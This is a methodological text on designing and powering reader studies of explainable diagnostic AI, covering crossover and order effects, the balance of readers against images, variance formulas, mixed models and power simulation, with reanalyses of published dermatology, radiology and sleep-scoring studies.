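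Carry-over is the hardest problem to remove from a within-reader design. A reader who has read several texts about irregular borders will probably keep checking borders after the texts stop. A reader who has seen a few absurd heat maps may distrust the same AI even when it no longer shows them. A between-reader design therefore usually suits lay readers, who have a lot to learn from an explanation. A within-reader design is more attractive for doctors, who are harder to recruit and already know the signs of disease.

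### Counterbalancing and washout

*Counterbalancing* means varying the order of conditions across readers so that practice and fatigue affect each condition equally. Four kinds of support can be arranged in 24 orders, but a team needs only four orders if, across them, each kind appears once in every position and immediately follows each of the others once.

This works for practice effects, but not for carry-over that runs in one direction. Suppose text raises accuracy by 4 points over the bare prediction because it teaches readers to check a mole's border. Readers who get the text second improve by 4 points. Readers who get it first keep checking the border after the text is removed, so they are equally accurate in both conditions. The average difference is 2 points, half the true effect. Comparing only the first condition each reader saw would recover the 4 points, but it discards half the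 data and makes the comparison between readers rather than within them.

The images also have to rotate across conditions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Each scorer worked under four conditions. The AI's suggestions came either from the start or as a review after the scorer had marked the recording alone, and either with or without explanations and confidence scores. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions for each scorer but tied each condition to one patient's recording.

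Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI served as a review. But every scorer reviewed one patient's night with explanations and a different patient's night without them. The AI had found 95% of the arousals in the first recording and 85% in the second. The researchers chose recordings on which the AI performed fairly similarly, and they also measured scorers' performance relative to the AI's. Neither step accounts for the possibility that one night was harder for a human to score than another. With the same four recordings and eight scorers, they could have paired every recording with every condition twice.

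A *crossover* design with a *washout* period avoids the problem by using the same images twice. Half the readers judge the images with advice alone, then return some weeks later to judge them with the explanation added. The other half do the reverse. The washout period gives readers time to forget individual images, but it does not make them forget what an explanation taught them about melanoma. Some readers will also not return for the second session. Researchers should withhold the correct diagnoses until that session is over, because surprising answers are easy to remember.

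### What a fixed sequence leaves open

Some studies take every reader through the same stages in the same order: no AI, then advice, then advice with an explanation. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study worked this way, and Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, also compared ordinary and explainable AI in a three-phase study. When the order never varies, the last step combines several effects:

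change from advice to explanation = explanation effect + practice + further thought − fatigue

Researchers can't work out the sizes of four separate effects from one measured change. The ultrasound clinicians improved slightly in the third round, when explanations were added, but they might have improved as much in a third round without them. Fatigue could equally have hidden a larger benefit. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Researchers can isolate the effect of the explanations by giving a random half of the readers the advice alone in the third round.

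### Human-first and AI-first

In a human-first design, readers give a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice, so researchers can count every changed diagnosis and check whether the change was an improvement.

The review conditions in the sleep study show how useful this is. The scorers' average F1 score, measured against a consensus of the experts, was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions, even though they accepted many of them. The average scorer's correct marks rose from 51 to 64, while false marks rose from 56 to about 90. Scorers rarely deleted their own marks. The consensus drew on the scorers' own unaided marks, which favours the first pass, but the before-and-after record still shows that they accepted good and bad suggestions alike.

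The drawback is that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may change how people treat that advice. Someone who has just typed "nevus" has to admit a mistake to accept the AI's diagnosis of "melanoma". The explanation then has to change the reader's mind, whereas in an AI-first design it can shape the first impression. An explanation effect measured in one order may therefore not hold in the other.

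The AI-first order is closer to how products work when they show the prediction on the screen with the image, but it records no unaided answer. Researchers can partly make up for this by adding a separate group that works without AI. This gives an average baseline but cannot show which individual answers the advice changed.

### An early test with radiologists

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that reached 60%, without further explanation. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers.

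The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% in the human-first group (one-sided p = 0.07). A sharper test compares findings just below and just above 60% confidence, the threshold for flags. These should look much the same on an X-ray, so a jump in reporting at that point is probably due to the flag. Reporting rose from 20% to 48% among AI-first radiologists and from 25% to 40% among human-first ones. In the researchers' regression, the jump was 24 percentage points for the AI-first group and 11 for the human-first group (p < 0.01).

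In the second step, human-first radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which raised the share of flagged findings they reported by only about 4 percentage points. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

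Commitment is one explanation, but the interface may also have contributed, since reopening a list of 33 answers takes more effort than changing one diagnosis. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were far more willing to revise, but they were diagnosing rashes they could seldom identify, while the radiologists were doing their ordinary work.

Accuracy was 91% with AI first and 90% with the human first. These figures are weak evidence about which order is better, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which experts seldom disagree. On those, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). This is consistent with their relying more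 on the AI whether it was right or wrong, but with so few radiologists the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Order in the skin-diagnosis experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the order of decisions on a much larger scale. The readers who saw the AI's advice first also answered twice, the second time with the advice hidden, so that both groups would make the same number of decisions.

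The table shows the AI-first result minus the human-first result, in percentage points. The accuracy figures come from statistical models that adjust for readers' characteristics and decision time.

| | Lay readers | Physicians (top-1) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | +5.4 | +22.6 |
| Final answer | −0.5 (95% CI −2.6 to 1.7) | +2.0 (95% CI −5.0 to 9.1) |
| Share of fully deferring readers, unadjusted | +8.4 on average | +19.0 with text |

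The first row compares readers who had the AI's help with readers who did not yet have it, so it estimates the benefit of the AI without relying on a before-and-after comparison. Its estimates are close to the 6.1 and 21.5 points that human-first readers gained between their two answers, so a second look at the image seems to have contributed little to those gains.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders in either group. The interval for lay readers rules out a large difference in average accuracy, but among physicians either order could be better by 5 points or more.

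Hiding the advice complicates the comparison because human-first readers gave their final answer with the advice on the screen, while AI-first readers had to rely on memory. Comparing the answers each group gave while the advice was visible avoids this problem, although the human-first readers had by then considered the image twice. Human-first readers were ahead by 0.7 points among lay readers and 0.2 among physicians in the published estimates, so the conclusion about average accuracy stays the same.

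The third row covers readers who were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among lay readers, this group was 8.4 points larger with AI first. Xu and colleagues tested the four kinds of support separately, and none of the differences was significant after adjustment (p = 0.067 to 0.170). But the group was larger with AI first in all four, by 7 to 10 points. A rough calculation pooling all 623 lay readers gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence that seeing the advice first made them defer to it more.

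The physicians' result is much weaker. About 19 physicians saw text in each order, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment the difference was 12.1 points (p = 0.150). This was also the largest of the four differences, and with the bare prediction there was almost none. Xu and colleagues suggest that text shown first may bias physicians more than other explanations do, but when they tested whether order mattered more with text than with each other kind of support, the p-values ranged from 0.306 to 0.850.

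### Is there a case for human-first workflows?

In their preprint, Xu and colleagues call their result "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe writes more cautiously that asking users for their own hypothesis first "might be more effective". The caution is justified because neither clinicians nor lay people ended up more accurate when they diagnosed first. It is especially justified for clinicians, since the evidence on deference is stronger for lay people.

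Human-first may still have an advantage, even though average accuracy was equal under the two orders. The published averages imply that about 42% of human-first lay readers deferred fully to the AI. If AI-first raised that share to 50%, accuracy on images with wrong advice would fall by roughly 6 points, which would matter to a hospital worried about rare but serious AI errors. Because wrong advice was rare, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1 point, which the experiment could easily have missed.

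The direct test is to compare the two orders on images with wrong advice. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that AI-first led to worse outcomes on these images for both groups, but their statistical tables on order cover only overall accuracy and the share of readers who deferred. Their data could provide a useful answer, since they include roughly 620 final lay decisions on wrong advice in each order.

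Until someone reports that comparison, asking readers to answer before they see the AI's advice is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that it benefits clinicians. It may also make them more likely to ignore good advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists largely disregarded advice that arrived after they had answered, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. A team that wants to recommend an order should randomly assign readers to one order or the other, keep the advice visible during the final answer in both groups, and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

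## Balancing the number of images against decisions per image

Xu and colleagues' 623 lay readers each judged 12 images, which produced 7,476 diagnoses in each round. The pool held 82 images, so about 91 readers judged each one. With the same number of diagnoses, a pool of 20 images would have given each about 374 readers, and a pool of 600 about 12. A larger pool gives a better estimate of how an explanation affects accuracy in general, but less precise results for each image.

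### Why more readers cannot make up for too few images

Suppose *n* readers get the AI's advice alone and another *n* get the same advice with an explanation. Each reader judges *m* images from a shared pool of *q*, and the researchers subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. If they repeated the study with new readers and new images, they would get a somewhat different answer. The variance of the answer measures how much it would change between repetitions, and it is roughly:

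variance of the difference = 2σ²_R/n + τ²/q + 2σ²_D/(nm)

The term 2σ²_R/n comes from differences in skill between readers, since chance may put more of the good readers in one group. Here σ_R is the standard deviation of readers' true accuracy, roughly how far a typical reader is from the average. Averaging over the *n* readers in each group divides the variance by *n*, and the 2 is there because the variances of the two group averages add.

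Individual decisions also involve luck. A reader who can diagnose 70% of moles will get ten out of 12 right in some sessions and six in others. We write σ²_D for the variance that remains in one decision after allowing for the reader and the image. Each group makes *nm* decisions, so the term for luck is 2σ²_D/(nm), which shrinks if the researchers recruit more readers or show each reader more images.

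The term τ²/q comes from variation between images. Each image has its own true explanation effect, which is the change in accuracy the explanation would cause if everyone judged that image. Text about irregular borders might raise accuracy by 20 points on a ragged melanoma and lower it by 10 points on a harmless mole with an uneven edge. The standard deviation of these effects across images is τ (tau). A pool that happens to contain many ragged melanomas will make the text look more helpful than it is. This term has no factor of 2 because both groups judge the same images, so each image contributes a single difference.

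The term τ²/q does not depend on the number of readers, so recruiting more of them brings the variance down towards τ²/q but never below it. With a million readers, researchers would know the average effect on their 20 images almost exactly, but they would still have only 20 images from which to infer the effect on others. Reducing τ²/q requires a larger pool of images.

The floor depends on how much the explanation effect varies between images, not on how much their difficulty varies. The X-rays in Kayser and colleagues' study differed far more in difficulty than the readers did in skill. But a hard image lowers accuracy with and without an explanation, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison if both groups see it equally often.

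*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a general version of this formula. It extends the same researchers' 2014 calculations of *power*, the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. They treat both participants and images as samples (*random factors*), as Gaube and colleagues did with doctors and X-rays.

In one of their examples, every participant judges the same items, half of which belong to each condition, and the true effect is half a standard deviation. If there are 32 items and differences between them account for 10% of the variance in responses, power approaches about 99% as the number of participants grows. If there are eight items and those differences account for 30%, the formula gives a maximum power of about 20%, however many participants there are. Judd and colleagues say that many researchers assume enough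 participants will always give adequate power. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

### A worked example

The following values are illustrative, not estimates from Xu and colleagues' data. Let readers' skill have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (σ_R = 0.10) and the explanation effect vary across images with a standard deviation of 15 points (τ = 0.15). A decision with a 70% chance of being right, scored as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If differences in readers' skill account for 0.01 of this and differences in difficulty for 0.03, then σ²_D = 0.17. Each group has 156 readers, about a quarter of the lay sample, and each reader judges 12 images from the pool of 82:

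variance = 0.000128 + 0.000274 + 0.000182 = 0.000584

The square root, 0.0242, is the standard error, or 2.42 percentage points. A true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of finding it significant at the 0.05 level. For this design, that is 2.8 × 2.42 = 6.8 points. The table shows how that figure changes with the number of readers and images.

| Readers per group | Images in pool | Detectable difference |
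|---|---|---|
| 156 | 82 | 6.8 points |
| 312 | 82 | 5.8 points |
| 156 | 164 | 5.9 points |
| Unlimited | 82 | 4.6 points |
| 156 | 20 | 10.6 points |
| 312 | 20 | 10.0 points |
| 156 | 40 | 8.3 points |
| Unlimited | 20 | 9.4 points |

With 82 images, doubling the number of readers helps about as much as doubling the number of images. With 20 images, doubling the readers helps very little, and even an unlimited number of readers would leave the study less sensitive than the original design of 156 readers and 82 images. This fits Judd and colleagues' rule of thumb that enlarging the smaller sample usually helps more, unless the larger one varies much more.

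A rule that counts only decisions would miss the effect of the number of images. In the worked example, each group makes 1,872 decisions whether the pool holds 20 images or 82, but the detectable difference is 10.6 points with 20 images and 6.8 with 82. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words. The number of words in that recommendation matters as much as the number of observations.

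The hardest value to guess is τ. In the lay study, text beat the bare prediction by 4.8 points when the advice was right and did worse by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was right on 10 of the 12 images, that contrast alone produces a spread of about 4 points. Differences in how well the text fits each mole would add to this. If the true value of τ were only 5 points, the floor with 82 images would be 1.5 points. Doubling the readers would then reduce the detectable difference from 5.2 to 3.8 points, while doubling the images would reduce it only to 5.0. A team that does not know τ should run the calculations for its design with both a low and a high value.

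If τ is close to 15 points, several published comparisons used too few images to support claims about new ones. Among lay readers, text explanations beat the bare prediction by an average of 2.9 points, below the 4.6-point floor for 82 images. Asking for a diagnosis before and after the advice removes much of the error due to readers' skill, but it does not lower the floor. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, all the radiologists read the same 20 cases, and step-by-step reasoning beat the standard output by 7.2 points, below the 9.4-point floor for that number of cases. For Gaube and colleagues' six X-rays, the floor would be 17 points, although their doctors were already so accurate that the effect of the arrows probably varied by less than 15 points between images.

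These studies may describe the effects on their own images accurately. If a team wants to know only about those images, it can leave out τ²/q, which lowers the detectable difference in the worked example from 6.8 to 4.9 points. But a hospital or an app will use the AI on new images, so studies meant to inform such uses need to keep the term.

### What a single image can show

A larger pool lowers the floor but leaves fewer decisions for each image. This makes it harder to say which images readers find difficult, or on which ones an explanation misleads them. If the true accuracy on an image is 70%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is:

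standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / decisions on that image)

The lay study had about 91 decisions per image in each round, but dividing the readers by kind of support and by order leaves fewer in each group.

| Readers included | Decisions per image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All readers in one round | 91 | about 5 points |
| One kind of support | 23 | about 10 points |
| One kind of support in one order | 11 | about 14 points |

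Researchers can distinguish an image that half of readers get right from one that 80% get right with 91 decisions per image, but often not with 11. The lay data are therefore enough to show which moles were hard overall, but not to show that text misled readers about a particular mole.

Comparing two kinds of support on one image is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. With 23 decisions for each, the standard error of the difference is 13.5 points, so only a difference of about 38 points would be reliably detectable. Even if text had exactly the same effect on all 82 images, the most favourable result among them would be about 33 points above the average by chance. An article that presented that mole as a case where text was especially helpful would be reporting chance variation as a real difference.

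Image-level results are still worth examining. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, reanalysed an experiment in which 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs. An expansive pose barely changed how often they chose Black partners on average (23% against 22%), and the original researchers concluded that pose did not matter. But students chose one Black man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one, and about half of the photographs showed significant effects. An explanation could likewise improve diagnoses of some moles and worsen those of others, with an average effect near zero.

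Simonsohn recommends plotting each item's effect next to the range that chance would produce if the true effect were the same for every item. He thinks researchers should choose items that let them tell why an effect occurs, and that five to ten can often be more than enough. He rejects the usual reason for using large pools, which is to make the average apply to other items.

That is good advice for testing a mechanism. To learn whether the words "irregular border" change how people see a border, a team could carefully choose ten moles with smooth and ragged edges and collect many decisions on each. Ten moles would be a poor basis for estimating how much an app's explanations help its users, however many people judged them. The plots are useful in both kinds of study, provided that each image has enough decisions to distinguish the differences from chance.

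Such data can also help a team estimate τ for its next study. The variance of the observed differences between images is τ² plus the variance due to chance. With 23 decisions per image for each of two kinds of support, chance alone would give the observed differences a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If τ were 15 points, the standard deviation would be about 20. With 82 images, researchers could distinguish between these two standard deviations, even though they could say little about any one image. Xu and colleagues have organised their images and results for sharing with other researchers, so a team planning a similar experiment could start from real data instead of a guess.

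### The physicians' images

Xu and colleagues explain their pool sizes only by saying that they balanced the variance of the images against an adequate number of decisions per image. They do not report a calculation or say how many decisions they considered adequate. The lay study's 91 decisions per image is reasonable, but the physicians' study had far fewer.

The 153 physicians made 1,836 diagnoses in each round. The preprint gives two conflicting sizes for the image pool, 182 and 282, which work out to about 10 and 6.5 diagnoses per image. The larger pool seems more likely, because the four main diseases alone add up to 190 images.

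Diseases also differ widely around the average of 6.5. Each physician saw two images of each of the four main diseases with correct advice, two more images drawn from those four diseases with wrong advice, and two images of other conditions. If the images with wrong advice were spread evenly over the four diseases, the preprint's counts imply the following numbers.

| Disease | Images | Physicians per image | Physicians per image and kind of support |
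|---|---|---|---|
| Atopic dermatitis | 82 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Pityriasis rosea | 54 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Lyme disease | 27 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma | 27 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| Other conditions | 92 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

On average, only about one physician saw each image of atopic dermatitis with a text explanation. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how text affected physicians on a particular image.

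This also weakens the preprint's examples of cases where physicians or the AI did better. To find them, the researchers picked images that the AI got right and people most often got wrong, and vice versa. They suggest that the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle and worse when they were atypical. Suppose five physicians judge each image and each has a 40% chance of diagnosing it correctly. All five will get about one image in 13 wrong, even if every image is equally hard. Picking the most extreme cases will therefore include many that occurred by chance. The lay examples are more reliable because each image had many more readers. Xu and colleagues describe all the examples as initial directions for future work, and the physicians' examples can support little more than that.

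A smaller pool of images would have made this study only slightly less sensitive. With the same illustrative values and about 38 physicians for each kind of support, the detectable difference is 10.3 points with 282 images and 11.0 with 82. The shortage of physicians limited the study much more than the choice of images did. Using 82 images would have raised the average to about 22 decisions per image but left fewer images for estimating the effect on each disease.

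### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many images each reader judges and how many images are in the pool. It can choose the number per reader first, because that depends mainly on how much effort it takes to recruit and train a reader.

Each reader adds a variance of σ²_R + σ²_D/m, where m is the number of images the reader judges. Showing more images reduces σ²_D/m, the part due to chance in individual decisions, but not σ²_R, the part due to the reader's skill. In the worked example, the two parts are equal at 17 images per reader, and each additional image reduces the variance by less.

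*Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for repeated trials and shows the pattern in data from 504 people who played a card-gambling game. Increasing the number of choices per person from five to 40 cut the sample needed for the same power from 400 people to 200. A further increase to 100 choices brought little more benefit. The formula has no term for differences between items, so it can help choose the number of images per reader but not the size of the image pool.

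Other work in psychology favours recruiting more people over giving each person more to do. *How Many Participants?* used a large set of reaction times to simulate smaller experiments, and found that a fixed total of trials usually gave the most power when divided among many participants. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* also concluded that adding people gives the greatest power. But finding a doctor takes the same effort whether they judge two images or 30, so these results don't mean that a team should recruit hundreds of doctors to judge two images each.

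Let *c* be the effort of recruiting and training one reader, expressed as the number of images they could judge for the same cost. For a fixed total cost, the variance due to readers is smallest when:

images per reader = √(c × σ²_D/σ²_R)

With the illustrative values, σ²_D/σ²_R is 17. If recruiting and training a lay reader costs as much as having them judge ten images, the best number of images per reader is √170, or about 13, close to the 12 that Xu and colleagues used. If recruiting a physician costs as much as having them judge 60 images, the best number is about 32. Judging 32 images instead of 12 would reduce the detectable difference in the physicians' study from 10.3 to 8.3 points with the same number of physicians. The formula doesn't account for fatigue, so a pilot should check whether readers become careless or hurry towards the end of such a long session.

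The pool should then be large enough for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The floor gives the minimum:

smallest possible pool = (2.8 × τ / difference to detect)²

A pool of this size would require an unlimited number of readers. Doubling the pool is a sensible starting point, because images and readers then contribute equally to the variance. The table applies this rule to the illustrative values, with 12 images per reader and rounded figures for the balanced plan.

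| Difference to detect | Smallest possible pool | Pool in a balanced plan | Readers per group in that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 18 | 35 | 75 |
| 5 points | 71 | 140 | 300 |
| 3 points | 196 | 390 | 840 |

Each balanced plan provides about 26 decisions per image in each group, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If images are easy to obtain and readers are scarce, the team should use more images and somewhat fewer readers. Images can also be hard to prepare, since each may need a biopsy result, several explanations and ratings from three experts. To draw conclusions about individual images as well, the team should decide how many decisions each image needs and recruit enough readers to provide them. The minimum also applies separately to the images with wrong advice, which are usually a small part of the pool.

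Choosing very similar images reduces τ, so the study needs fewer of them, but Judd and colleagues point out that restricting the items in this way also restricts the conclusions. For example, the results of a study that used only clear, centred photographs of textbook melanomas would apply only to photographs of that kind.

The same trade-off arises in labelling data for AI systems. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed number of labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. The first extra label on an item improved predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the next one. The paper presents this as a finding about its own datasets, not a general rule.

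*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset, and from 9 to 20 in another, once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. An analysis that ignores differences between readers can therefore make a study design with few readers look better than it is.

### Giving each reader part of the pool

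A pool of 140 images is too large for most readers to judge in one sitting. A *planned-missing design* solves this by giving each reader only a subset of the images, which the researchers choose in advance. In Xu and colleagues' lay study, for example, each reader saw 12 of the 82 images.

The gaps do not bias the comparison, because the software creates them independently of how a reader would have answered. If readers could skip images, they would probably skip the hard ones, and their accuracy would look too high. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) tested the approach with simulated data, varying how many items each person rated and how many people rated each item. Two standard methods for fitting the statistical model gave reliable estimates and adequate power even with a substantial share of the ratings missing. The paper also cites earlier simulations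 suggesting that a study may need more than 100 items to detect small effects.

Judd and colleagues illustrate the advantage of giving each participant different items with an example of 30 participants who each give 15 responses. The study uses 15 items if everyone judges the same ones, and 450 if everyone judges different ones. They show that using different items for each participant is always more powerful for estimating the average effect, but finding 450 suitable items may be impossible, and only one participant judges each item. Their compromise is to form three groups of ten participants and give each group its own 15 items, for 45 in all.

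When separate groups read different images, researchers can't tell whether one group did worse because its images were harder or because its readers were weaker. In the labelling data, giving separate sets of raters their own batches of items also increased the overall variance. Overlapping lists let researchers compare images across the whole pool, because the shared images link readers who otherwise saw different ones.

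For the lay study, the researchers could have made 156 different lists of 12 images, with each image on 22 or 23 lists as far as the quotas for disease, skin tone and wrong advice allowed. They could then have given every list to one reader in each of the four support groups. All four groups would have judged the same images equally often, so differences in image difficulty would have cancelled out. Drawing each reader's images at random balances difficulty only approximately. In the worked example, the imbalance would raise the detectable difference from 6.8 to about 7 points. Using shared lists would avoid this small loss without adding readers or images.

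Some readers will leave before finishing, and others will fail the attention check. The software should shuffle each list for each reader so that early departures do not always remove the same images. It should also reassign a lost reader's list to the next person who joins the same group. Otherwise, the groups that lose the most readers will end up with an uneven set of images.

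## Calculating power and analysing the decisions

The claim that explanations do harm when the AI is wrong rests on the smallest part of the data. In Xu and colleagues' lay study, the AI was wrong on two of the 12 images each reader saw. A design that can detect a 7-point difference across all 12 images may be far less sensitive on those two.

Xu's team did not report how many of the 82 images carried wrong advice. If the share was the same as in each reader's set, it was about 14. With 156 readers per group and the same illustrative variances as before, the variance of the difference between two kinds of support on wrong-advice images is:

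variance = 0.000128 (readers) + 0.001607 (images) + 0.001090 (luck) = 0.002825

The standard error is 5.3 points, so the detectable difference is about 15 points, compared with 6.8 points for all 12 images. When the advice was wrong, text explanations lowered lay readers' accuracy by 6.5 points more than the bare prediction did. If that were the true difference, a study like this would find it significant only about 23% of the time. An estimate would have to exceed 10.4 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate the harm by at least 60%.

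| Readers per group | Wrong-advice images per reader | Distinct wrong-advice images | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 2 | 14 | 14.9 points |
| 312 | 2 | 14 | 13.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2 | 14 | 11.2 points |
| 156 | 6 | 14 | 12.8 points |
| 156 | 2 | 42 | 11.7 points |
| 156 | 6 | 42 | 9.0 points |
| 300 | 6 | 84 | 6.4 points |

Only the last design could reliably detect a loss of 6.5 points. Six wrong predictions among 12 images would make the AI look useless, so each reader would have to judge 36 images to keep the AI's accuracy at 83%. If the explanation effect varied less between images, with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, the original design could detect a difference no smaller than 10.5 points, which is still well above the observed difference.

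### Testing whether lay readers and experts differ

As with the skin-tone gaps, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that an explanation affects the groups differently. Suppose text lowers accuracy by 10 points among lay readers and by 6 among doctors, each with a standard error of 4 points. Only the result for lay readers is significant (p = 0.012, compared with 0.13 for doctors). But the difference between the two effects is only 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points (p = 0.48).

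To show that an explanation affects the two groups differently, a study must test the *interaction*, the difference between the two effects. Xu and colleagues report no such test between lay readers and physicians, but their tables allow a rough one. On images with wrong advice, text changed accuracy relative to the bare prediction by −6.2 points among lay readers, after adjustment, and by +2.8 points among physicians. The difference is 9.0 points (standard error 7.3, p ≈ 0.21), so the experiment does not establish that wrong text harms lay readers more than physicians.

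The result is different for reliance in general. Text widened the gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by 11.3 points among lay readers, and narrowed it by 12.8 points among physicians. The effects differ by 24.1 points (95% CI 5 to 43, p ≈ 0.013). This is fairly good evidence that text affected the two groups differently, even though the physicians' own result was not significant. However, the comparison was chosen after the results were known, and the groups did different tasks.

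The published interval for the physicians' figure runs from 1.1 to 24.5 points, which excludes zero, but the p-value in the same row is 0.117. The calculation above uses the variance in that row because it implies an interval from −3 to 29 points, which agrees with the p-value.

Interactions require large samples to detect. If the effects in the two groups have equal standard errors, the difference between them has a standard error 1.41 times as large. Detecting a difference as large as the effect in one group therefore takes about twice as many readers and images per group as detecting that effect, and detecting a difference half that size takes about eight times as many.

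### A model of individual decisions

The best way to analyse these experiments is to keep every decision as a separate row of data, marked with its reader and its image. A logistic mixed model then predicts the probability *p* that a given reader is right about a given image:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁E + β₂W + β₃EW + (r₀ + r₁E) + (v₀ + v₁E)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct diagnosis, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. E is 1 if the reader gets an explanation and 0 if they get the advice alone. W is 1 if the advice is wrong and 0 if it is right. The β terms are *fixed effects*, averages that apply to everyone:

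- β₁ is the explanation effect when the advice is right.
- β₁ + β₃ is the explanation effect when the advice is wrong.
- β₃ is the interaction, which shows whether the explanation effect depends on the advice being right.

The terms in brackets are *random effects*, which vary from one reader or image to the next. The random intercepts are r₀, which is higher for more skilled readers, and v₀, which is higher for easier images. The random slopes r₁ and v₁ allow the explanation to help more with some readers and images than with others. As in Gaube and colleagues' analysis, the model treats readers and images as samples and estimates how widely each term varies.

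The design determines which slopes the data can support. If each reader gets only one kind of support, as in the lay study, nobody can observe how an explanation changes that reader, and r₁ has to go. A slope for wrong advice, r₂W, can replace it, since every lay reader saw both right and wrong advice. The image slope v₁ should stay, because readers in both groups judge the same images. In the R package lme4, a standard program for such models, the within-reader version takes one line:

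`correct ~ explanation * wrong + (explanation | reader) + (explanation | image)`

To compare lay readers with experts on a shared task, researchers add group and its interactions with E and W to the model. They should also report the model's predicted accuracies, because effects measured in odds and in percentage points can lead to different conclusions when accuracy is near its maximum.

### What goes wrong when images are averaged away

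A simpler analysis calculates each reader's average accuracy and compares the groups' averages. This discards information about which images produced the result, and its conclusions apply only to the images in the study.

Suppose an explanation has no average effect across all possible wrong-advice images, but its effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points. The helpful and harmful effects will rarely cancel out exactly across the 14 such images in one study. In an analysis of reader averages, this imbalance will look like a general effect and give a significant result in about one study in five instead of one in 20. Quadrupling the number of readers raises the rate to about two in five, because the study then measures the accidental imbalance more precisely.

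Xu and colleagues used linear mixed models, but they do not state which random effects they included, and their tables list only the fixed effects. The confidence interval for text against the bare prediction is 15 points wide both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. A reader's average over the ten images with right advice should be much more precise than the average over the two with wrong advice. The equal widths therefore suggest that the analysis reduced each reader's results to one average for right advice and one for wrong advice, then treated both as equally reliable. If so, the published result for wrong advice looks more certain than it is, and the result for right advice looks less certain.

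Those two errors roughly cancel in the combined test, which gave p = 0.032 for lay readers. The error from ignoring variation between images would not cancel. If the explanation effect varies between images by 15 points, accounting for this raises the p-value to about 0.10. If it varies by 5 points, the p-value is about 0.04. The contrast between lay readers and physicians is less sensitive to this variation, since allowing for 15 points raises its p-value only from 0.013 to about 0.03. Anyone with the individual decisions could replace these approximations by fitting the full model.

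### Estimating power by simulation

The variance formula is a quick guide, but it cannot easily handle logistic models, uneven quotas or readers who leave early. Simulation can handle these by running the planned study many times on invented data.

1. Take the variances of the random effects from a pilot or a published study. A small pilot estimates them poorly, so try a low and a high value for each, above all for the image slope v₁.
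2. Choose the smallest effect worth finding. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, generally recommend the smallest difference that would matter clinically. A study sized to find the effect seen in a pilot will have too little power if the true effect is smaller.
3. Invent one complete set of data. Draw a skill for each reader and a difficulty for each image, assign images by the study's own quotas, and use the model to calculate the chance that each answer is right. Draw each answer at random with that probability, and remove a realistic share of readers.
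4. Analyse the invented data with exactly the model planned for the real data, and record whether the main comparison is significant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power. At 80% power, 1,000 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 1.3 points.

If the power is too low, the team changes the number of readers or images and starts again. The R package simr automates much of this process for models fitted with lme4. Hillis and Schartz describe a similar loop for choosing the effect size, in which researchers revise the effect or the power if the required sample exceeds their resources. They would urge a team to seek more resources if it can only look for a 10-point effect but would care about a 5-point one.

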